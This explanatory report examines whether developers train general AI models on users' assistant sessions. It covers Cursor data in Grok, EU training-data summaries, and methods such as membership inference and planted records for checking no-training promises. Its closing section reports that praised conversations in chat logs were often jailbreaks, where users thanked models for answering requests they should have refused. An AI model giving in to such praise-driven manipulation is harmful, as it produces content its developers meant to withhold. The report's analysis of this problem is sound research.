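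The analyst is also unlikely to find out. Only the organisation's owners can see or change the setting. According to *Complimentary Tokens Being Charged (Again)* (2026), another forum post, some API responses include a billing field that names OpenAI as the payer, but the toolmaker's software receives that field and the analyst would not normally see it. A sentence in a long privacy policy might satisfy the contract without her noticing it.

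A toolmaker that wants the free tokens could handle this more honestly by asking each user for permission to share their requests. OpenAI lets developers turn on sharing for selected projects only, so the toolmaker could send requests from users who agree through a shared project and everyone else's through a private one. It would get free tokens only for the shared requests and would have to pay for the rest.

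## Which general models are known to have been trained on assistant usage data?

Contracts and free-token offers show what developers are allowed to do with users' sessions, but outsiders learn what developers have done mostly from what the companies publish, by choice or because the law requires it. The most striking disclosure is about Grok and comes from Cursor, the company that makes the coding assistant.

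### Cursor's data in Grok

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" on how users work with code and software tools. Cursor wanted the model to learn from existing software as well as developers' exchanges with coding agents, which show how developers work and how agents interact with files and tools.

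Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, was a coding specialist, so any Cursor sessions used to train it would have improved only a coding product. Grok 4.5 was the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. The companies added science and mathematics tasks, research papers and other professional work to the training data, and Cursor recommends the model for data science, finance and law. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the launch, describes it more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI has since put its successor, Grok 4.6, into add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. Someone drafting a memo in Word may therefore be using a model trained on programmers' Cursor sessions.

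"Trillions" must mean at least two trillion tokens, or about a third of the text used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. A forecasting tool that used 20,000 tokens a session, as in the port example, would need 100 million sessions to produce that many. But most of Cursor's tokens are probably code that the assistant read. A coding agent may open dozens of files, some of them repeatedly, to carry out one short instruction, so the total is a poor measure of how much users contributed.

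SpaceXAI confirmed a further use of Cursor data when it released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. A footnote in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) discloses extra training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data to improve coding and agentic performance". SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated the same day to cover Grok 4.6, also mentions the workflow data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the extra training but doesn't mention user data.

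This "supplemental" training came after pretraining and before the final stages of fine-tuning and RL, much like midtraining for Olmo 3. The model therefore probably learned by predicting the text of the sessions, without anyone scoring its attempts. The large volume of Cursor data in Grok 4.5 suggests the same method.

Grok 4.6 scores higher than Grok 4.5 on tests of agents. It completes 26.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 15.7%. On APEX-Agents, which simulates projects in banking, consulting and corporate law, its score rises from 47.1% to 57.5%. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very long engineering tasks, it rises only from 29.4% to 31.9%. SpaceXAI also ran the supplemental training for longer, added data written by other models and improved its training recipe, so these scores cannot show how much the Cursor data contributed.

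### Whose sessions were they?

Cursor does not specify in its announcement which users or plans the data came from, what period it covers, or how the company treated people who had turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that limits what happens to their code. The contracts could show which sessions Cursor had permission to include, but not which ones it included.

Axios reported at the launch that SpaceXAI had already acquired Cursor. But preparing and training a model like this takes months, so Cursor was probably still a separate company when the work began. If so, many of the sessions came from people who had signed up with an independent company and may not have expected their work to help build Grok.

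SpaceXAI does not explain in the footnote how it or Cursor anonymized the workflow data. Removing names and email addresses is fairly easy, but a company's code can still identify the company through product names, comments or the systems it connects to. Cursor also lets users choose among models from several companies, so a session record may contain answers from a model made by one of SpaceXAI's rivals. Cursor does not say in its announcement whether the companies removed those answers before training.

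### What the EU makes developers disclose

Cursor chose to announce its part in Grok 4.5, but developers in the European Union must now disclose some of this information. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in, which covers every stage of training, from pretraining to the final adjustments.

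The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty begins when a model reaches the EU market, so SpaceXAI did not yet have to provide a summary for Grok 4.5 in July, when it launched the model outside the EU. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

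The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data. The provider must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model", including their prompts, and whether it trained on interactions with its "other services or products". A provider that used such data must describe the products it came from and tick whether it was text, images, audio or video, but does not have to give the amount. The European Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets, and asks only for "minimal information" about user data.

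The form also excludes some user data from these two questions. Providers need not count customer data that they use to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, which is reasonable because that data does not normally reach the general model. Data that users license to providers under commercial agreements belongs in another part of the form. A toolmaker that lets OpenAI train on its API traffic in return for free tokens has arguably made such an agreement. If so, OpenAI could train on that traffic and still leave it out of its answers about user data.

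### What six developers answered

Anthropic, Meta and Google report training on both kinds of interaction. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from people who sent feedback or allowed training. Anthropic adds that it may use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. Those employees include AI researchers, so some records may show people building AI systems.

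In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, Meta answers yes to the question about interactions with the model. It describes the products only as "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram", without naming Meta AI, the company's assistant. But Meta had told Europeans in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train models on their questions to Meta AI.

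Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and gives conversations in the Gemini apps as an example of user data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists interactions with the model as well as data from users of other Google products.

OpenAI and Mistral each report training a model on data from users' interactions with their other products, but not with the model itself. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists ChatGPT and Codex as sources, limited to individuals who have not opted out. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model, contains the plainest statement of the six, that Mistral trained the model on user interaction data, subject to an opt-out.

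| Developer and model | Interactions with this model | Other products | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No | Yes | Individuals' use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | Chats and coding sessions, with feedback or permission; employees' use of internal models |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, in the model card | Yes, in the model card | User data including chats with the Gemini apps |
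| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Services like Facebook and Instagram |
| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B | No | Yes | User interaction data, subject to an opt-out; names no product |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Interactions with Grok, subject to settings and opt-outs |

The two noes probably come from a literal reading of the question. The public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI had no public conversations with that exact model to train on. Its years of conversations with earlier models count as data from another product, ChatGPT. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* takes a similar answer for GPT-5.5 to mean that OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and Codex but no "model-interaction logs". That seems mistaken, because a ChatGPT conversation is a log of someone interacting with a model. A yes to either question counts as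 spillover.

Some developers answer no to both questions, as Maynard found in the summaries for Apertus from Switzerland, Bielik from Poland and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Developers can therefore build a general model without their users' data, but these three are well behind the leading models, and the comparison cannot show whether user data would have helped.

The descriptions are often more cautious than the ticks. OpenAI and SpaceXAI tick yes, then write that they "may use" interactions to train their models. The tick is the better evidence because it is the company's answer to a question about what it did to train a particular model.

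### Where the Cursor data appears

For SpaceXAI's entry in the table, the section on user data is misleading on its own, because it describes interactions with Grok but doesn't mention Cursor. The Cursor data appears three pages earlier, in a general description of the training text, and only in connection with the extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.5 itself, SpaceXAI refers to "data from users and contractors" and third-party content but doesn't name Cursor as a source, although Cursor had announced its trillions of tokens five weeks earlier.

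If Cursor was a third party when it supplied the data, the data would naturally go in the field for private datasets, where providers must list the main ones if they are publicly known. SpaceXAI entered "Not applicable" there. If Cursor was already part of the company, it belonged among the company's own products in the section on user data. The lawyers who filled in the form may have seen "workflow data" as something other than user data. But a Cursor user who read just the section on user data would conclude that SpaceXAI had trained only on conversations with Grok.

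### How good the summaries are

In the first months, developers mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing only brief descriptions of their training data with the models they released in late 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it calls an exhaustive search.

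Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept count since then. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the lab's count for early August. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and the latest version of its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists another 46 models that seem to need one. Enforcement has probably led to more summaries, though developers also released many new models in that time. The lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply.

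The list of missing summaries is preliminary. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it concedes that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate one if Sol is based on Luna. Summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI keeps its own on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the lab found some of the others by accident. There is no official register, as Maynard points out, so a model can be on the missing list even though its developer has published a summary.

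Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 checks to grade the summaries, 14 of them on user data. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily people can access and understand the information). The best summaries come from small open projects such as Pleias, which earned A+ for both. The six summaries in the table above all received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness.

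Those grades cover the whole document, so they are only a rough guide to what the companies disclose about their users. Many of the faults the AI Accountability Lab describes concern web crawling and copyright, such as failing to list the websites a company has crawled. On user data alone, the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 86% for transparency and 100% for usefulness, although Meta's disclosure consists of two ticked boxes and a nine-word description. The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives Mistral 73% and 50%, including zero for clarity, perhaps because Mistral describes the data without naming the products it came from. But Mistral explicitly says that it trained this model on user interactions, while Meta's description would fit almost any model it makes.

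A high score means that a company filled in the form well, but its answers may still be false. The lab cannot inspect Meta's training data, and Maynard notes that no outside body audits the answers. He also objects that the form records whether a developer used a source but not how much of it. A company that trained on ten thousand conversations and one that trained on ten billion would both tick yes. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand changes, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular pieces of content went into training.

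### How firmly each case is established

The evidence is best for Olmo 3, because its developers published its training data, including conversations from WildChat. Anyone can read what users asked in those conversations, but the public can't inspect the commercial models' training data in the same way.

The best evidence that a general model was trained on assistant usage data is a developer's statement about that model by name. All six models or model families in the table have one. These statements are fairly credible, since a company gains little by falsely telling a regulator that it trains on its users' conversations. Cursor's claim about Grok 4.5 needs slightly more caution, because in citing "trillions of tokens" Cursor is also advertising data that its rivals lack. SpaceXAI confirms the use of Cursor data for Grok 4.6 in a form for regulators, where it had less reason to boast. A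 statement about a company's models in general is a little weaker as evidence. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, for instance, lists information from users among the data sources for its AI systems as a group.

Other uses are permitted but unconfirmed. OpenAI is allowed to train on API traffic that toolmakers share in exchange for free tokens, but it describes only individuals' use of its products in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. GitHub is allowed to pass individual users' Copilot sessions to Microsoft, but that permission alone doesn't show that any particular Microsoft model was trained on them. The analyst's port question would belong in this group if her toolmaker had opted in to sharing.

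Allegations are even weaker evidence, and some concern a different kind of data. The AI Accountability Lab mentions that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped Reddit users' comments to train Claude. Those comments are website posts, so even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't show whether any model was trained on assistant usage data.

The products developers name in these disclosures are chatbots, coding tools and social networks, and none is specifically a forecasting, research or decision-support tool. This is only weak evidence that such tools don't supply training data, because the EU's questions about user data cover a provider's own products. If an independent toolmaker sold its sessions to a developer, the developer would report them as a private dataset and would have to name it only if the deal was publicly known. Some forecasting questions probably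 also reach developers through ordinary chatbots. If the analyst had asked ChatGPT about the port from a personal account, without opting out, her question would be among the conversations OpenAI may have used to train GPT-6 Astra.

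## Can a promise not to train on customer data be checked?

Outsiders today have no way to confirm that the developer of a commercial model has kept a promise not to train on customer data. Suppose the developer whose model drafted the port forecast made this promise to the toolmaker. To prove it kept the promise, the developer would have to show that no training run included the analyst's question, the model's draft, her correction or anything made from them. Still, some checks make a breach riskier or harder, and a few might catch one.

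Training on data derived from the session is the hardest to rule out. The developer could have another model reword the question and train the general model on the new version. It could also use the analyst's preference for 70% over 40% to train a reward model, then use that reward model to train the general model. In either case, a search of the general model's training data for her text would find nothing.

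A promise to delete customer data is easier to check than a promise not to train on it. To check for deletion, an auditor can search the developer's databases and backups for the record. To rule out training, the auditor would need a list of every training run since the record arrived, including abandoned experiments and unreleased models, and would have to trace each dataset back to its sources. If the developer has already trained on the record, deleting it doesn't undo the training and leaves the auditor with less evidence. The training-data summaries that the EU requires don't solve this, because no outsider audits them.

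### What a developer risks by breaking its promise

The toolmaker can sue for breach of contract, but it first needs some sign of a breach. It may also have to prove a loss, and it would struggle to show what one forecasting session was worth to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The contract may limit how much it can recover.

Regulators can do more. The FTC, the US regulator for consumer protection and competition, warned in a January 2024 staff post that companies selling access to models may be liable if they break a promise not to train on customer data, whether "directly or through workarounds". That wording might cover a developer that rewords customers' questions before training on them. The warning applies to promises in advertising as well as in contracts, and a company can also break the law by leaving out important facts. Taking business customers' commercially sensitive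 information may also break competition law.

In past cases the FTC made companies delete models built wholly or partly with unlawfully obtained consumer data. That would be a severe penalty for the developer of a general model. But the post is guidance, and the cases it cites involve consumer products such as Alexa, an ovulation tracker and a photo app, not a developer that secretly trained on API traffic.

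The FTC has also warned companies about quietly changing their terms to allow training on data they already hold, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. These warnings give developers a reason to comply, but customers can't use them to check whether a developer has complied. An investigator can demand internal records, which a customer can't do without a lawsuit, but still needs a reason to look. That reason would probably come from an employee who reports the breach.

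### What auditors look at

Many companies offer business customers an audit report as reassurance. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines the controls a company uses to protect its systems and data. The auditor might take a sample of requests to open customer logs and check that a manager approved each one. OpenAI says its SOC 2 audit confirms that its controls meet industry standards for security and confidentiality.

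ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and has a process for recording where its data comes from. The auditor can ask to see examples of those records.

Neither standard requires the auditor to search a training dataset for customers' text. A developer could ask its auditor to test something more relevant, such as the filter that removes business accounts before data reaches the training team. Customers can often get the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, so the toolmaker could check whether it includes such a test. A report without one is evidence that the developer protects data from intruders and careless staff, but it provides very little evidence about training. Even if the report includes the test, the auditor would have checked only the pipeline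 that the developer described.

### Keeping nothing to train on

Zero data retention leaves a developer with nothing to train on later. OpenAI's version keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs and doesn't store responses for later use, even if the customer's software requests it.

Several exceptions remain. Besides customers' evaluations, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning data and the state of agents run through its agents service until the customer deletes them, so the promise does not cover the agents service at all. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests, and it retains images that its filters flag as possible child abuse material. Outside services that a model connects to have their own rules. If OpenAI moves a customer to "Safety Retention" for a powerful model, it can store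 prompts that its filters flag and let staff read them. None of these exceptions would normally apply to an ordinary text question about a port strike.

A customer can also lose zero retention when it adopts a newer model. Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic argued that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic later relaxed the 30-day rule but still applies it by default, and it describes zero retention for the Fable models as a temporary option for eligible customers.

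In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic denies that it wanted the data for training and claims that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission". This statement is unusually clear about the past as well as the future, and proof that it was false would harm Anthropic, but customers still can't confirm it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to monitor for misuse without holding readable data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer either stores the content or holds the keys to encrypted copies at OpenAI. The developer's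 servers still have to read each prompt to answer it, so the customer has to trust the developer not to copy it then.

### When a court stops the deletion

A court order can prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs of its models' outputs. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that the order covered temporary chats as well as API outputs that OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days.

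The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no copies to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* dates the judge's order lifting it to 9 October. Later that month OpenAI still held some data from April to September, and said that only a small legal and security team could open it. OpenAI also said that the preservation order didn't change whose data it could train on, and nothing in the case suggests that it trained on the preserved logs. But OpenAI couldn't guarantee deletion after 30 days to customers who relied on it.

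### Looking for traces in the model

Membership inference tests the model instead of the company. A model learns to predict its training text, so a text may be slightly more predictable to the model if it was trained on it. But it is hard to know how predictable the text would have been anyway. For example, "Will the port close before the end of March?" is easy to predict for any model trained on the news.

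Testers therefore like to compare the model with a reference model that didn't train on the text. For a text of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{model}}(t_i)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(t_i)\big],$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that each model gives to the next token after reading the ones before it. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text.

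Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text often do little better than guessing without a good reference model. A large model is usually trained on a text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, and the trace this leaves is small compared with the natural differences between texts. Some earlier tests looked much better because they compared older training texts with newer texts that couldn't have been in the training data. A program could tell those two groups apart by their topics and dates without using the model.

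In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper used a method that takes much more computation, training many reference models of up to a billion parameters. They showed that strong tests can beat guessing, but in practical settings the AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

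The most informative experiment so far is on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the model's official midtraining on 50 billion tokens with one change. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a nearly ideal reference.

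For documents that the model had never seen before, one exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect was consistent, but too small to identify most documents. With the ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Without a reference, the best method reached an AUC of 0.566.

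They also found that training on similar documents makes a model more familiar with documents it never saw. For scientific papers, this indirect effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on the paper itself. The analyst's question might therefore be familiar to a model trained on public articles about port strikes, even if the developer never used her session.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used a weaker reference, the public version of the model from before midtraining. The later stages of fine-tuning, preference training and RL left 89% of the average effect intact. So a toolmaker with thousands of sessions might have a chance of detecting training on them, if it also had similar sessions that it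 had never sent to the developer.

### Why familiarity is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better test of this kind couldn't prove that a commercial model was trained on someone's data. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show how often the test would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the data. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the data, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out.

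Comparing the text with other texts doesn't fix this. Newer articles differ from older ones because they mention newer events. An author's unpublished drafts are also a flawed comparison for a published book, because other people quote and discuss the book once it comes out, so a model can learn its characters' names without being trained on the book itself. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how an accused company could exploit a related weakness by showing the court that the test also flags similar texts the company never used.

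Banaei and colleagues' results don't contradict this argument. The researchers could measure the effect because they controlled the training and randomly chose the data that went into it. Although a customer can't control a developer's training, it can randomly choose what data to send.

### Planting a record

Zhang and colleagues recommend a test that relies on that random choice. The toolmaker could run it as follows.

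1. Write a question about a made-up port and a shipment with a nine-digit number. Make 100 versions that differ only in the number, with each number chosen at random.
2. Pick one version at random. Give a sealed copy of the list and the choice to a lawyer, so that nobody can claim the toolmaker picked the winner afterwards.
3. Send the chosen version through the API and keep the other 99 private.
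4. When the developer releases a new model, rank all 100 versions by how probable the model finds them.

If the developer didn't train on the planted version, the model has no reason to favour it, and it comes first with probability 1 in 100. More generally, its chance of landing in the top $k$ of $N$ versions is at most

$$\frac{k}{N}.$$

The toolmaker doesn't need to know anything about the developer's other training data. The model may assign some numbers a higher probability than others, but drawing the number at random keeps this from biasing the test. A private question about a fictional port also avoids the publication problem, because nobody else will write about that port.

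Ranking first among 100 versions is still weak evidence, because a toolmaker that ran the test on 20 models would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. It could reduce that risk by using 10,000 versions instead of 100, or by planting several unrelated records. If it planted ten, each with its own list of 100 versions, three or more would come first by luck only about once in 8,800 attempts.

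Sending the same record repeatedly makes a breach easier to detect, because the trace grows each time the model trains on that record. Banaei and colleagues measured this with scientific papers. The table uses their detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, equivalent to requiring first place among 100. The last two columns are for someone who initially considers training and no training equally likely.

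| Times the model trained on the record | Chance of catching it | Probability of training if the test is positive | Probability of training if the test is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 14% | 93% | 46% |
| 4 | 41% | 98% | 37% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% | 18% |

After one exposure, a positive result raises the probability of training from 50% to 86%, while a negative result barely changes it, so the test can expose a breach but can't prove compliance. Even the last row applies only if training used the text in a form the test can detect. The detection rates are rough because Banaei and colleagues had about 100 pairs for each number of repeats and a better reference model than any customer would have.

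A developer could defeat the test without trying to. Developers remove duplicates, so eight identical records might become one. The toolmaker could put the same shipment number in eight different questions, but a filter for personal data or meaningless text might still remove the number. If another model paraphrases the question, it may drop the number but keep the useful part of the question. A developer who wanted to cheat could look for planted records and discard only those.

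Limited access is another problem, because commercial APIs usually don't return the probability a model assigns to text the customer supplies. The toolmaker could instead give the model the first half of the record and see whether it completes the shipment number, but that would require the model to have memorised the record much more thoroughly. To score all the versions, the toolmaker also has to send them to the developer, which weakens any later test with the same list.

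RL is perhaps the most serious gap in the test. If the developer used the port question for RL, the model would practise answering it without learning to predict its words, so a number planted there would leave little or no trace. Fine-tuning can have the same effect, since developers often train only on the response. The test therefore works best when a developer trains the model to predict the whole log, which is the crudest use of it, and may miss uses that could be more valuable.

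Zhang and colleagues also discuss watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text's choice of words. Training on watermarked text can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text carries the pattern, but one toolmaker's traffic would make up far less than that. A long, exact copy of a private session in a model's output would be much better evidence, though a model rarely memorises a text so completely after seeing it once. Benchmark authors put marker strings in published tests for a similar purpose.

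### Hardware that keeps prompts from the developer

Confidential computing could protect a prompt even while the model is processing it. The model runs in a protected area of the processor that the server's operator can't look into. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests from the chip a signed fingerprint of the program running there. It then compares this with the fingerprint of a program that outsiders have inspected, a process called attestation. If the two match, the software encrypts the prompt so that it can be decrypted only inside the protected area. As long as the program can't save the prompt or pass it on, the developer never gets a copy to train on.

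This replaces a claim about every training run with a narrower one about a single program. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. He also lists difficulties, including software updates and what to do when something goes wrong. Every update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the new program before customers can rely on it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the system that monitors for abuse.

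Apple, Google and Meta already run services of this kind, according to the same post. OpenAI presented its own, Private Inference, in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report on the test, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built the system or when it will launch. Until outsiders can inspect the software, customers can't tell how much the attestation proves.

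The hardware would protect only what passes through it, not the toolmaker's own copy of the session. It also would not reveal whether the developer had trained on sessions from before the toolmaker switched.

### Proving what a model trained on

A proof of training data would test the promise more directly. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset and training program before a run and save copies of the model during it. An auditor would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that each saved copy leads to the next. If the results matched, the auditor could search the dataset for the toolmaker's records.

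Repeating part of a training run is possible, at least for a small open model. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order of OLMo 2's midtraining data and restarted training from a published copy of the model. But hardware can make two runs differ slightly, so an auditor has to accept an approximate match and might miss a small amount of undeclared data. A commercial developer would also have to show the auditor data that it regards as a trade secret.

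A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that disclosure, because it lets a company prove a statement about its data without showing the data. Researchers have built such proofs for small models, but they still require far too much extra computation to use in training a leading model. No major developer appears to offer its customers either kind of proof.

Both kinds would also miss derived data unless the developer kept much better records. If the declared dataset contained a reworded version of the port question, the proof would show that the model trained on that text, but not that the text originated with the analyst. The developer would have to log the origin of every derived example, including the labels used to train its reward models, and the auditor would need a way to check that log.

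## How is a training signal extracted from conversations, and how much does it improve a model?

Most conversations with an assistant contain no rating, so a developer who wants to learn from them has to infer from the user's next message whether the last answer was good. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this on public logs, and the resulting models do improve. But most of the improvement seems to come from the users' questions and the models that answer or grade them, and only a little from what users thought of the answers.

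### The public logs

Nearly all of this research uses two collections of about a million conversations each. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered the first, *WildChat*, by putting two free chatbots online. Users didn't need an account but had to agree that their conversations could be published. They connected from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

These users differ from ordinary ones. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and links to them spread on Reddit, so many users probably had technical backgrounds. The anonymity may also have attracted people with something to hide. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of the toxic material was sexual. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or similar help. Only 14% asked for analysis or an explanation of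 a decision, the category closest to the port question.

WildChat is also less varied than its size suggests. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) removes conversations whose opening messages repeat a ten-word sequence found elsewhere in the data, which leaves only 135,901 of the million. Some of the repeats probably come from people using a template to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Conversations of this kind form their own cluster in *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs.

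*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the other million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the replies in about half of the conversations, and GPT-4 in fewer than 1%. Most of the questions were about software, and some visitors seem to have used scripts to submit questions in bulk.

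Many users came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls these evaluation sessions and describes adversarial and explicit prompts as tending to come early in them. Someone who tries to make a chatbot fail and then writes "wrong" isn't a disappointed customer. The insurance analyst doesn't closely resemble either group, because she needs the answer for her work and knows enough to correct it.

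### What counts as feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in users' messages into five kinds. They read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. The examples below are hypothetical messages from the analyst after seeing the 40% draft.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases out of 101 |
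|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I mean a strike that shuts the whole port. How likely is that by 31 March?" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Does that include the ballot?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, the union has already balloted its members." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That can't be right." | 13 |
| Praise | "Thanks, that's very helpful." | 9 |

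Users rarely praise a model, probably because praise, unlike a correction, doesn't get them a better answer. Corrections are the most useful kind of feedback for training because they show what a good answer should have contained.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS sample, 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, after the team dropped one conversation with a faulty label.

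Those rates are too high for the logs as a whole. The LMSYS conversations came from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' labelled set, which was built from conversations containing feedback. About 59% of WildChat conversations end after one reply, so they can't contain feedback on it. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in WildChat's longer conversations and found it in only 12.8% of them. This rate is probably lower because the studies define feedback differently. For example, "Make it longer" could count as a complaint about the last answer or just as the next step in the work.

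A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a model for this too, but its labels are poor. With Liu and colleagues' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback in complete conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. When it had to choose among the five kinds of feedback and "no feedback", it was right 49% of the time. On the same task, agreement between members of the team had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A current model might well do better than GPT-4o-mini.

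### Why praise can mark a jailbreak

Praise can be an unsafe signal to train on. In both logs, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to produce something its developer had trained it to refuse. Users in these conversations praised the model to encourage it to go further.

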